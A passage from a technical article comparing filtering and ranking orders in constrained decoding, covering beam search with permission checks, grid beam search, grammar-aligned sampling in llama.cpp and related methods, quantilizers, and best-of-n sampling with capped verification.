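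When permission verdicts are fixed, checking the top k options in an exact ranking returns either the best permitted option or nothing. Beam search can also return a permitted sequence that is not the best, and the output does not show that a better one was lost.

### How the best sequence gets lost

One cause is that the program checks permission only after cutting the beam to its width. On the tree, ax and bx fill the beam, so the program discards two permitted sequences just before the check. Fixing this takes little extra computation, because the program has already scored all four sequences and only has to check them before discarding any. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) skip the last cut for this reason in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Their search keeps 20 prefixes and considers 40 next tokens for each, so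 it ends with up to 800 sequences to check instead of 20.

Beam search can also lose the best permitted sequence by keeping a prefix that contains nothing forbidden but has no permitted ending. Suppose the rule also forbids ay. A check of only the tokens so far still accepts a, so the search keeps a and b and returns by. A better check tests whether the prefix is *completable*, meaning that at least one permitted full sequence extends it. This check removes a at the first step, so the search keeps b and c and returns cx. With this check, forbidding ay improves the result from 0.06 to 0.16, even though neither search would have returned ay.

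Even a perfect test for completable prefixes doesn't help with the original rule. All three first tokens have a permitted ending, so the test removes none of them, and the beam still drops c because it has the lowest probability so far. Token a ranks first with a probability of 0.5, but most of that comes from ax, which is forbidden. The agent that went left for a forbidden option worth 10 made the same mistake. If the search ranked each first token by its best permitted ending, the scores would be 0.05 for a, 0.06 for b and 0.16 for c, and a width of 1 would be enough. Computing those scores exactly usually requires the long search that the beam was meant to avoid.

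### Checking at every step

Engineers working on language models that write SQL database queries had an early reason to check validity before a query was complete. Some systems let the model finish several queries and then discarded the invalid ones, which required wide beams. One system needed widths of 16 to 64, and another used 100. In *PICARD*, Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) moved the check into the search. For each prefix, PICARD takes the k most probable next tokens, discards all others unchecked, and uses a parser to test the prefix with each of the k tokens added. It sets the score of a rejected token to minus infinity, much as token masks do in random sampling.

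PICARD therefore checks the k top-ranked tokens at every step, where k is small. With k = 1 on the tree, it would consider only a, then only ax, reject that, and return nothing. In practice, the choice of k made little difference, and the least for the largest model, presumably because a well-trained model usually ranks a valid token near the top.

Without PICARD, 12% of the largest model's queries failed to run. Adding it left 2% of the outputs unusable, all because the search ended without a valid query. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 74.4% to 79.3% with a beam width of 4 and k = 2.

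Scholak and colleagues also ran the same checks only when the model proposed to end a query. This helped much less, and the gap began to shrink only at large beam widths. Even so, the test gave late checking an advantage, because rejected queries never took a place in the beam. They would have taken places if the program had filtered a finished beam. These figures don't measure how often PICARD found the most probable valid query, because measuring that would require a much larger search.

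*Enhancing SQL Query Generation with Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, a more recent paper by Princis, David and Mycroft, combines checks on incomplete and complete queries with backtracking. On the tree, a search that backtracks could return to c after finding that a and b lead to little.

PICARD can't run all its checks immediately, because an SQL query names its columns before its tables. For a question about car makers and models, one model generated a query that correctly selected the columns "maker" and "model" but then named a table that doesn't have both. PICARD rejects this query after parsing the part that names the table. If it rejected every prefix that didn't yet name a table with the right columns, it would reject the correct query too.

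### Rules that later tokens can satisfy

Some violations are permanent. If a rule bans a word, every continuation of a prefix containing that word also breaks the rule, so beam search can remove the prefix immediately without losing a permitted sequence. But if a rule requires a word, every permitted sequence violates the rule until that word appears.

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*, explain why simply checking for required words doesn't work, either before or after ranking. Their example is a caption that must contain "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". A program that applies this rule to every prefix rejects all captions at the first word, since one word can't meet both requirements. A program that applies it only to finished captions may need an impractically wide beam if the model assigns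 such captions low probability.

A text that can no longer satisfy one rule may still be able to satisfy another. Cooper and colleagues estimate how likely a language model is to reproduce a passage from its training data with at most a few changes. They measure changes by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts differ, and by Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

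Suppose the passage is "the old man sat down", each word is one token, and the rule allows two changes. The prefix "old man sat" differs from the passage at all three positions. Under Hamming distance, no continuation of this prefix is permitted, because later words can't undo a mismatch. Under Levenshtein distance, "old man sat down again" is permitted, because adding "the" at the front and deleting "again" restores the passage. If the rule uses Levenshtein distance, a program that counts mismatches by position would wrongly discard this text after three words.

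To avoid this, the search compares the prefix with every opening part of the passage, from no words to all five, and discards the prefix only if all of them are more than two changes away. This test never rules out a permitted text, but it can keep a prefix that cannot become one. For example, if the rule allows only one change, "old man sat down" passes because it is one insertion away from the passage. But the output must have five words, and adding any fifth word makes it two changes away. Such a prefix can still push a better one out of the beam.

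Cooper and colleagues compared this filtering during the search with filtering only at the end. Filtering during the search found near-copies with a higher total probability and often took less computation.

When certain words are required, the test for completable prefixes removes almost nothing until late in the search, because almost any prefix can still be extended to include them. A plain beam therefore fills up with fluent prefixes that lack those words. Near the maximum length, the test forces the words in wherever there is still room.

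### A separate beam for each state

Anderson and colleagues solve this by comparing prefixes only with others that have made the same progress towards meeting the requirements. A *finite-state machine* records this progress. For the caption, it has four states: neither requirement met, only the chair, only the table, and both. Each state has its own beam, so a prefix that contains "table" isn't dropped in favor of more probable prefixes that mention neither piece of furniture. The search returns only captions from the state where both requirements are met.

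In the tree, a and b lead to the same state because only y may follow either. The token c leads to a different state because both x and y may follow it. Even with a width of 1 per state, the search keeps a and c and returns cx.

According to *Partially-Supervised Image Captioning* (2018), this method guarantees that the machine accepts the returned sequence, but the solution is only approximate. The search still ranks prefixes in the same state by their probability so far. If c were not available, a search with a beam width of 1 would keep a, drop b, and return ay, which has probability 0.05, instead of by, which has probability 0.06.

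The number of beams doubles with each added requirement, because m separate requirements can be met or unmet in 2^m combinations. Anderson and colleagues used at most four requirements, which takes 16 beams, but ten requirements would take 1,024.

### Grid beam search

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, group prefixes by how many required tokens they contain, regardless of which ones. With ten single-token requirements, this reduces the number of beams from 1,024 to 11.

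*Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) goes further by dividing a single beam of fixed width among these groups. If a group can't fill all its places, the unfilled ones go to neighboring groups. For five required words and a width of 10, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Which prefixes compete | Most prefixes kept per step |
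|---|---|---|
| One beam per state | Those with the same required words | 320 |
| Grid beam search | Those with the same number of required words | 60 |
| Post and Vilar | As in grid beam search, within one shared beam | 10 |

Post and Vilar tested their method on English-to-German translation, requiring words taken from human translations. The search included the required words even with a beam width of 5. But with four randomly chosen words at that width, the translations matched the human ones less well than translations with no required words. The required words should have helped, but the search had put words in poor places to include them.

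Grouping prefixes by the fewest tokens they still need also brings back the loss of the best permitted sequence on the tree. Papay and Klinger (2026) use this grouping in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* to restate grid beam search for any rule that a finite-state machine can check. The prefixes a, b and c each need one more token, so they share a beam. With a width of 2, the search drops c and returns the sequence by, as plain beam search with a filter does.

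### Easy words first

Papay and Klinger show that grid beam search tends to place common required words first and leave rare ones for the end. In their example, a text must contain four words, a, b, c and d, ordered from most to least common. The model assigns slightly higher probability to texts that start with rare words, so the most probable text is "dcba". With a width of 3, the beam for prefixes with one required word keeps a, b and c but drops d. The search therefore loses "dcba" at the first word and returns a text that has d last.

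Beam search does not distinguish between a prefix that already includes the rare word and one that still needs it. Papay and Klinger's *fair grid beam search* corrects for this by estimating the probability of the remaining tokens. It multiplies each prefix's probability by the average probabilities of the tokens on the most probable route to a permitted text. These averages come from texts the model has already generated for similar tasks.

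The correction works on the tree. Suppose x has an average probability of 0.6 and y of 0.1. Both a and b must still be followed by y, so a scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and b scores 0.03. Since c can be followed by x, it scores 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. With a width of 2, the search keeps c and a, and returns cx. But the estimate ignores context, so it can favor the wrong prefix in other cases.

In the first experiment, TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters, wrote one-sentence stories that had to contain five random common words. The words were not in the prompt. Each method produced one story for each of 1,000 sets of words.

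| Method | Correlation between a word's frequency and its position | Average negative log-probability (lower is better) | Seconds per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam per state | 0.018 | 58.40 | 46.6 |
| Grid beam search | −0.100 | 60.81 | 21.2 |
| Fair grid beam search | 0.027 | 60.48 | 22.0 |

Grid beam search has a small but statistically significant negative correlation, which means that common words came earlier. The correlations for the other two methods are not significant. Fair grid beam search removed the bias, but its stories were typically only 1.4 times as probable as those from grid beam search, while stories from one beam per state were typically 11 times as probable. Fair grid beam search therefore recovered only about a seventh of the lost log probability, so most of the loss has a source other than word order. One beam per state also kept far more prefixes in total, so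 the experiment doesn't show which method is best for a given amount of computation. However, one beam per state took only 2.2 times as long as grid beam search, and the extra time may be worthwhile for a handful of requirements.

The second experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 400 sets of related concepts from the CommonGen dataset. Any form of a word counted, so "ran" satisfied "run". The correlation was −0.28 for grid beam search and −0.06 for the fair version. The fair version's average log-probability was higher by more than 1, so its texts were typically at least 2.7 times as probable. The −0.06 may come from remaining bias or from the natural order of words in such sentences. A run with one beam per state could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Papay and Klinger left it out because the machines had many more states.

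In both experiments, the prompt omitted the required words. Users would normally include them, but in preliminary tests, including them changed their average probabilities so much that fair grid beam search became erratic. The results are therefore strong evidence for the bias but weaker evidence that the remedy works in ordinary use.

### When a beam is guaranteed to agree

If the verdicts are fixed and both methods break ties the same way, beam search returns the same sequence as filter-then-rank exactly when two conditions hold. The best permitted sequence and all its prefixes must survive every cut, and the program must check the final sequences correctly. A beam wide enough to hold every completable prefix meets the first condition, but the search is then exhaustive. If no sequence is permitted, both methods return nothing.

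A sequence is also safe if its probability q is above 1/(w + 1). Each of its prefixes has a probability of at least q, because adding tokens never raises the probability. Beam search drops one of these prefixes only if w other candidates are each at least as probable, which would bring the total to at least (w + 1)q. That total would exceed 1, which is impossible because the candidates at any one step are mutually exclusive.

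With a width of 20, the guarantee covers sequences with a probability above 4.8%. Few long texts are that probable. On the tree, the guarantee covers cx only from a width of 6, although a width of 3 is enough to find it.

Less probable sequences often survive too. Cooper and colleagues point out that a 50-token text with a probability of at least 0.001 can depart from the model's top-ranked token at most nine times. Each token that isn't ranked first has a probability of at most 1/2, so ten of them would bring the text's probability below 0.001. Such a text therefore stays near the top of the ranking at almost every step. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a beam search of width 20 found near-copies whose combined probability was 89% of the total estimated from 10,000 random samples. But the permitted texts there are ones the model has memorized. If a rule forbids what the model prefers,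 the best permitted sequence ranks lower, and a narrow beam is more likely to lose it.

Widening the beam is less reliable than raising k in a top-k check, because a wider beam can lose a sequence that a narrower one finds. Suppose everything is permitted and sequences have three tokens. The first token is a with probability 0.5 or b with probability 0.45. The most probable two-token prefix starting with a has probability 0.2 and only one possible ending. Two prefixes start with b, each with probability 0.225, and each splits evenly into three endings, giving sequences with probability 0.075. A search of width 1 follows a and returns the sequence with probability 0.2, which is the best of all. A search of width 2 keeps both a and b at the first step, but then keeps only the two prefixes that start with b and returns a sequence with probability 0.075. The best permitted sequence ranks first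 here (r\* = 1), so a top-k check would find it with any k.

Using one beam per state always finds the best permitted sequence, even with a width of 1, if the probabilities of all later tokens depend only on the current state and the position in the sequence. Two prefixes in the same state then have the same permitted endings with the same probabilities, so the more probable prefix always leads to a result at least as good. Language models don't meet this condition, because they predict each token from the whole text so far. In the tree, a and b share a state, but y follows a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.2.

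We can sometimes confirm afterwards that a beam search found the best permitted sequence, because no sequence is more probable than any of its prefixes. If every prefix the search discarded as too improbable was less probable than the permitted sequence it returned, no other permitted sequence is better. In the tree, a search of width 2 that returns *by*, with probability 0.06, can't rule out a better sequence starting with *c*, because it discarded *c* when its probability was 0.2.

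## Do the two orders agree when the choice is random?

Beam search looks for the single most probable permitted sequence. Chatbots usually draw each token at random instead, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Each option's probability is the same whether the program checks permission before or after the draw, as long as it draws from fixed weights and draws again whenever an option fails. The order matters if the program shortens the list before drawing or checks a text one token at a time.

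### Drawing again until an option passes

If an agent draws once from the eight-option menu, with probabilities proportional to utility, and then checks permission, it often ends up with no permitted option. *Redraw-until-permitted* repeats the draw from the full menu until an option passes the check. It selects d, f and g with the same probabilities as filtering first (7/16, 5/16 and 4/16).

To prove this for any menu, let w(x) be the weight of option x, W the total weight of the menu and V the total weight of the permitted options. Each draw produces x with probability w(x)/W and passes the check with probability p = V/W. The procedure returns a permitted option x after exactly n failures with probability

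(1 − p)^n × w(x)/W.

Adding this up over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives w(x)/W × 1/p, which equals w(x)/V, the weight of x divided by the total weight of the permitted options. Filtering first gives x the same probability.

The procedure needs 1/p draws on average, or 3.25 on this menu. With a limit of three draws, it returns nothing 33% of the time. When it returns an action, the odds between d, f and g are still 7 to 5 to 4. Returning d whenever all three draws fail would change those odds.

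The program can also delete each rejected option before drawing again. It still returns x with probability w(x)/V, by induction on the number of forbidden options. If this holds for menus with fewer forbidden options, the program returns x on the first draw with probability w(x)/W, or after first drawing a forbidden option with probability (1 − V/W) × w(x)/V, and these add up to w(x)/V. On the example menu, deletion reduces the average from 3.25 draws to about 2.5, and the program never takes more than six. Drawing options without putting them back arranges them in a random order, so this version is a full scan of a random ranking.

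### Luce's choice axiom

The proof relies on each option's weight staying the same when other options are removed from the menu. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this as a principle of random choice. His *choice axiom* requires that the odds between two options not depend on the rest of the menu. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, they should still do so when the menu also has juice.

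The axiom amounts to saying that the two orders agree. Let B be a menu and A the permitted part of it. If every option has some chance of selection, the axiom says that

P(x from A) = P(x from B) / P(any option in A from B).

The left side is the probability of x if the chooser filters first, and the right side is the probability of x if the chooser redraws until the result is permitted. So the two orders agree for every permission rule exactly when the chooser satisfies the axiom.

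The two orders disagree for some sensible choosers. In a well-known counterexample, a commuter tosses a coin to decide between car and bus and, if there are two buses, tosses again to decide between the red one and the blue one. The probabilities are 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. Suppose the commuter's ticket isn't valid on the blue bus. Filtering first leaves the car and the red bus, with probability 1/2 each. Choosing first, and starting again whenever the blue bus comes up, gives the car 2/3 and the red bus 1/3, because only bus results are discarded.

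Checking whether people satisfy the axiom takes a lot of data. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Luce's characterization requires observations from all possible menus, and the axiom has no content if people only choose between two options.

The two orders can also disagree when some options have zero probability. A chooser who always takes the best option draws option a from the eight-option menu every time, so redrawing never ends, while filtering first returns d. The odds between d and f on the full menu are zero to zero, so the axiom can't link them to the odds on a shorter menu. Economists have since extended Luce's model to such cases. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* traces much of this work to a theorem in Luce's own book.

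One extension, the *general Luce model*, fits a permission check well. As Caliari and Petri (2025) describe it in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, the chooser first makes a shortlist and then draws from it using fixed weights. *Regularity* is the condition that adding an option never makes another one more likely to be chosen. They show that the model satisfies regularity for every set of weights exactly when the shortlist satisfies Sen's properties alpha and beta.

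A shortlist passes this test if each option's verdict is fixed, but Horton's verdicts fail because they violate beta. Suppose a rescuer chooses at random, with weights of 1 for doing nothing, 8 for saving one person and 1 for saving two. If saving two is impossible, the rescuer does nothing 11% of the time. When saving two becomes possible, saving one drops off the shortlist, so the rescuer does nothing half the time. Both orders still agree on each menu if every verdict is based on the full menu.

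### Shortening the list before or after the mask

Language models give a small probability to each of many thousands of unlikely tokens. Programs therefore often *truncate* the list of tokens before drawing one, for instance to the k most probable. To enforce a rule, they apply a *mask*, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. The result depends on whether truncation or masking comes first.

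Suppose the model gives tokens a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that a is forbidden, and that k = 2.

| Procedure | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, then truncate | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Truncate, then mask | 1.0 | 0 |
| Truncate and draw; if rejected, mask, truncate and draw again | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the mask removes a, and both remaining tokens fit on the list. In the second, a and b fill the list, and the mask then removes a, leaving only b. Redrawing from the truncated list also gives b every time, because c is not on that list.

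In the third row, the program first draws from a and b, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. If it draws b, it keeps b. If it draws a, it starts again, applying the mask first, and then gets b with probability 0.6. The total probability of b is 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The third procedure produces a mixture of the other two. If t is the probability that the first draw fails, the output follows "truncate, then mask" with probability 1 − t and "mask, then truncate" with probability t. Without truncation, those two are identical, so the mixture matches them both. A single try followed by a masked draw would then select b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4, as filtering first does.

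The two orders disagree because truncation depends on which tokens are available. Token c makes the shortlist when b is the only other token, but not when a is also present. The odds of b against c are therefore 3 to 2 if the mask comes first, but b is certain to be chosen if truncation comes first. Other common cutoffs have the same effect. *Top-p* keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.8, it keeps a and b if applied before the mask, but b and c if applied after it. *Min-p* drops tokens whose probability is less than a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.5, the threshold before the mask is 0.25, which excludes c. After the mask, the threshold is 0.3, and c stays because its probability is 0.4.

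Temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less predictable, doesn't cause this problem by itself. It raises each token's weight to the same power, regardless of which other tokens are on the list, so programs can apply it before or after the mask. If a program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random, the first and third procedures select the same one. Like any top-k check, the second returns nothing if the k most probable tokens are all forbidden.

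### What llama.cpp does

llama.cpp is a widely used open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. Users can give it a *grammar*, a set of rules that the entire output must match, for example to get valid JSON, a common data format. By default, it follows the third procedure. martindevans, in *Grammar Resampling*, a proposal to add the same method to another project, lists the steps:

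1. Draw a token without using the grammar.
2. Check whether the grammar accepts that token.
3. If it doesn't, start again with the grammar applied first.

The reason is speed, since a grammar takes longer when it has more tokens to check. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the first draw passes 95% of the time. Masking first takes 32,000 checks per generated token, while llama.cpp's method takes about 1,600 on average. Plain redrawing would take only about 1.05 checks on average, but it could run for a very long time where permitted tokens are rare, and it would never end if truncation had removed them all.

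The project briefly tried a different approach. On December 17, 2025, *common : restore grammar-based rejection sampling* (ggerganov, 2025) brought the old behavior back, after the developer had underestimated how many people use grammars and how slow they are. The grammar_first setting is off by default. Turning it on applies the mask before truncation, which is slower but ensures that all the remaining candidates fit the grammar, not only the selected one.

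In the discussion of that change, another developer suggested computing the accepted tokens for each grammar state in advance. This would greatly reduce the computation needed to mask first and remove the main reason for checking afterwards. But a single character, such as an emoji, can span several tokens, so the program would also have to record how much of a character it has produced.

The size of the distortion depends on the truncation settings. *Provider*, the documentation for llama-cpp-agent, a separate program that connects to llama.cpp, gives defaults of 40 for top-k, 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p. Suppose a forbidden token has a probability of 0.6 and two permitted tokens have 0.36 and 0.04. Top-p drops the 0.04 token on the first try because the other two add up to 0.96. Ignoring temperature, llama.cpp selects that token 6.25% of the time overall, compared with 10% if it masked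 the forbidden token first.

This distortion is largest when allowed and forbidden tokens both have substantial probability. It is small if the first draw nearly always fails, because llama.cpp then nearly always masks first. It is also small if forbidden tokens have almost no probability, because the mask then barely changes which tokens survive truncation.

### One token at a time or whole sequences

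Even without truncation, masking each token differs from filtering whole sequences. Suppose every sequence has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Permitted second tokens have 1% of the probability after A and 99% after B.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a permitted ending | Probability of both | Share after filtering whole sequences | Share with masking |
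|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 91.7% | 10% |

Both first tokens can lead to a permitted sequence, so the mask removes neither, and A comes first 90% of the time. After A, the mask forces the program to choose one of the rare permitted tokens. If the program instead generated complete sequences and discarded the forbidden ones, it would discard most of those starting with A, and A would come first in about 8% of the sequences it kept.

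Redraw-until-permitted is still exact if the program restarts from the first token after each failure. If it redraws only the second token, it keeps A as the first and gives the same result as the mask.

At each step, masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Z, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. The probability of a complete sequence is therefore divided by the product of its Z values. Filtering whole sequences divides the probability of every permitted sequence by the same number, the overall pass rate. The two methods therefore agree exactly when the product of the Z values is the same for every permitted sequence the model can produce. In the example, masking multiplies the probability of sequences that start with A by 100, and of those that start with B by about 1.01.

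*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer example, adapted from earlier work. A model produces strings of five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, half the outputs start with 0, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

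### Grammar-aligned decoding

*Grammar-aligned decoding* aims to produce permitted sequences with the same probabilities that filtering whole sequences would give them. To correct the masking at each step, the program should multiply each next token's probability by the *expected future grammaticality* of the prefix that ends with that token. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) defines this as the probability that a random continuation of the prefix leads to a valid sequence.

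This gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for B, which are the right odds. It works for sequences of any length because rescaling at each step divides by the c of the current prefix, which cancels the same factor from the previous step. This leaves the original probability of the sequence divided by the overall pass rate.

The constrained recursion for a robot's actions also looked ahead to permitted steps, but it chose the best one. Here the program must add up the probabilities of all permitted continuations, which is impractical for long texts.

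Rejecting whole sequences avoids this calculation, but it can take far too many attempts. If each token of a 50-token text has a 95% chance of being valid, about 8% of texts pass, so the program needs 13 attempts on average. At 80% per token, it needs about 70,000.

ASAp, a method from 2024, estimates c from its own earlier outputs. It initially treats every continuation it hasn't sampled as valid, so its first output comes from ordinary masking. It then subtracts the probability of the invalid continuations it encountered. In the two-token example, the first output starts with A 90% of the time. If it does, ASAp records that only 1% of what follows A is valid, and the probability of A falls to 8.3% for the next output. In longer texts, it finds the invalid branches one output at a time, so the bias can last much longer.

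*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a method that is designed to waste fewer attempts than ordinary rejection while remaining exact. Older adaptive methods stop the model from repeating a sequence that has already failed. This is the deletion method from the eight-option menu, and the same proof shows that it doesn't change the odds between permitted sequences. The newer method also rules out other invalid prefixes. One use is generating varied test files for the database program SQLite, where a biased sampler might keep testing the same parts of the code.

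Another approach starts from a valid but biased sequence and corrects the bias by repeatedly replacing the sequence. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes a change at each step and accepts or rejects it so that the long-run probabilities are correct. In the two-token example, a simple version proposes each new sequence by masking, always accepts a change from A to B, and accepts a change from B to A only once in 99 times. Every intermediate sequence is valid, but A still comes first 34% of the time after ten steps and 16% after twenty, so a user who stops early gets a biased output.

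### How well the corrections work

Researchers usually measure the remaining bias by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. *AdapTrack* (2025) tests a method of the same name, which had significantly lower KL divergence than both masking and ASAp on all four datasets. ASAp clearly improved on masking only for the five-digit strings, and it performed about the same as masking on two of the other datasets. On one dataset, masking did nearly as well as AdapTrack, and the paper suggests this is because the share of illegal tokens was similar everywhere. This fits the condition above, since masking introduces no bias when every permitted sequence loses the same amount.

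Özgü and colleagues estimate the correction before the program is in use. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 sequences with the unrestricted model and record which ones are valid. They train a small model to predict validity from the next token and the state of the parser, the part of the program that tracks the grammar. During generation, the program multiplies each masked probability by this prediction, which adds almost no time. The mask guarantees that the output follows the grammar even if the prediction is wrong.

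Their best version had a KL divergence up to 113 times lower than masking's and up to 235 times lower than ASAp's. The comparison with ASAp is partly unfair because the researchers limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar to save computation. The two figures imply that ASAp was at least twice as far from the target as plain masking in at least one case. The researchers estimated the target from the valid sequences among 1,000 draws, so the measure covers only sequences that the model produces fairly often.

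For some simple grammars, a program can compute the correction exactly. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) does this for finite sets of strings, regular grammars and balanced brackets. It also proves that the bias affects a broad class of *speculative decoders*, in which a quick method proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Checking the proposals against the masked probabilities reproduces those probabilities, including their bias.

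*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model under the grammar, with a reward that combines how probable the output is given the input with how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over taking the most probable valid token at each step. It also matched or beat beam search on two of the three tasks without taking longer to generate. But these gains don't measure agreement between the two orders, because training deliberately changes the probabilities that grammar-aligned decoding tries to preserve. The trained model may be preferable for getting one good answer, but a representative sample requires the original probabilities.

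### Quantilizers

Some designers use random choice because they don't fully trust the utility function. A *quantilizer* ranks the options by utility, keeps the top fraction q of the total weight, and draws at random from the options it kept. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to always taking the best option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

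Suppose ten options have equal weights and utilities from 10 down to 1, and q = 0.4. The options with utilities 10, 9, 8, 5 and 4 are forbidden.

| Order | Top 40% | Permitted options left |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and cut, then filter | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 7 |
| Filter, then rank and cut | 7, 6 | 7, 6 |

If the program filters afterwards, a single draw selects a forbidden action 75% of the time, and redrawing always returns 7. Filtering first returns 7 or 6 with equal probability. With q = 0.3, filtering afterwards would leave no action to choose.

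The difference affects the protection a quantilizer is supposed to provide. A quantilizer spreads its choice over a fraction q of the weight, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the original weights. If an option has a hidden harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a plain draw. Here 1/q is 2.5. A plain draw from the five permitted options gives each a probability of 0.2. Filtering first raises the probabilities of 7 and 6 to 0.5 each, which is within the limit, but filtering afterwards raises the probability of 7 to 1, five times its original value. The quantilizer then always takes the best permitted option, which is what it was meant to avoid.

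A program that ranks first can still get the right answer if it measures the fraction among permitted options only. Five of the ten options are permitted, and 40% of five is two. The program can go down the ranking until two options pass, which takes five checks, and then draw from 7 and 6. But to decide where to stop, it has to know the pass rate, which it must find by checking every option or estimate from a random sample.

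## What does best-of-n sampling return when few candidates are verified?

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n candidates at random from a generator such as a language model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The candidates form a menu that differs from run to run, and the score takes the place of utility. Unlike a quantilizer, which limits how strongly a program optimizes for utility, best-of-n sampling optimizes more strongly as n grows.

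Often the candidates must also pass a permission check. For computer programs, this may mean running each one against a set of tests. Tests can be slow, so many systems use *lazy verification*, checking candidates one at a time from the highest score down and stopping at the first that passes. Because the search continues through all n candidates if necessary, it returns the same candidate as filter-then-rank applied to those n, usually after fewer checks.

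If lazy verification is limited to v checks, it becomes a top-k check with k = v, so it returns nothing exactly when the v highest-scoring candidates all fail.

Suppose n = 16, each candidate passes with probability 0.1, and scores are independent of passing. With a cap of v = 4, all four checks fail with probability 0.9^4, so the program returns nothing about 66% of the time. In 18.5% of runs (0.9^16), none of the 16 candidates passes, so checking more of them would not help. In another 47%, at least one candidate passes, but none that passes ranks in the top four.

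*Pass@k*, a common measure, reflects only the first kind of failure. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes it as the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct, and distinguishes it from the verifier's job of picking which candidate to return. Here pass@16 is 81.5%, but the capped program succeeds only 34% of the time. Drawing more candidates raises pass@k but does not improve the capped program's success rate.

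### Filtering n draws or collecting n permitted draws

"The best of 16 permitted candidates" can mean that a program draws 16 candidates and removes those that fail the permission check, or that it keeps drawing until 16 have passed. A fixed menu avoids this ambiguity because nobody can add options to it. The proof for the full scan covers only the first procedure.

| | Draw 16, then filter | Draw until 16 pass |
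|---|---|---|
| Candidates drawn | 16 | 160 on average |
| Candidates that pass | 1.6 on average | 16 |
| Chance that none passes | 18.5% | 0% |
| Average share of permitted candidates that the winner outscores | 63%, if any passes | 94% |

The last row again assumes that scores are unrelated to passing. On average, the best of j permitted candidates outscores a fraction j/(j + 1) of all the permitted candidates the generator could produce. This is 94% for j = 16, but when the program filters 16 draws, j is usually only 1 or 2.

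A comparison of "filter first" with "rank first" is fair only if both start from the same number of draws. If filtering first collects 16 permitted candidates and ranking first scans 16 raw ones, filtering first will look much better, but only because it drew ten times as many. With 160 draws, lazy verification also returns a candidate that outscores about 94% of the permitted ones. It needs about 10 checks on average, whereas filtering all the draws needs 160.

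A language model with a token mask produces 16 permitted candidates in 16 draws, but it generally samples them with different probabilities than the unmasked model would.

### When high scores go with failing

Like any top-k check, a capped program does worse when the highest-scoring candidates tend to fail, and this can be hard to notice. Suppose 10% of candidates pass, 88% fail and have low scores, and 2%, perhaps elegant-looking programs with a subtle bug, fail but score higher than any that pass. The score is still a good guide to most candidates, since it ranks passing candidates above nearly all failing ones. The table shows how often lazy verification finds a passing candidate.

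| Candidates drawn | One check | Up to four checks | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59% | 81% | 81% |
| 100 | 13% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | under 0.1% | 4% | over 99.9% |

With one check, the program succeeds only if it draws at least one candidate that passes and no deceptive ones. The chance of this is 0.98^n − 0.88^n, which peaks at about 60% for n = 17 and then falls. With four checks, the program can succeed despite drawing up to three deceptive candidates, so the decline starts later. By 400 draws, it has drawn eight deceptive candidates on average, and they fill the top four places.

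Without a cap on the number of candidates checked, extra draws never cause a failure. A new candidate can't remove one that passes, so at worst it lengthens the scan. With a cap, a new candidate that ranks high but fails can use up a check, leaving the best permitted one unchecked.

### Which kind of answer gets the highest score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains this decline for best-of-n without any check. A *reward model*, a program trained to score answers, picks the winner. The paper studies how often that winner is correct, which is also how often lazy verification with v = 1 would succeed.

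The winner is correct only if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. Suppose each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The highest of m scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is then roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln m).

The expected highest score among m answers is their mean score plus the standard deviation multiplied by a factor that keeps growing with m. If the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out than those of correct ones, an incorrect answer will eventually score highest as m grows, even if incorrect answers score lower on average.

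Writing c for correct and w for incorrect answers, Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect ones catch up when n is about

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

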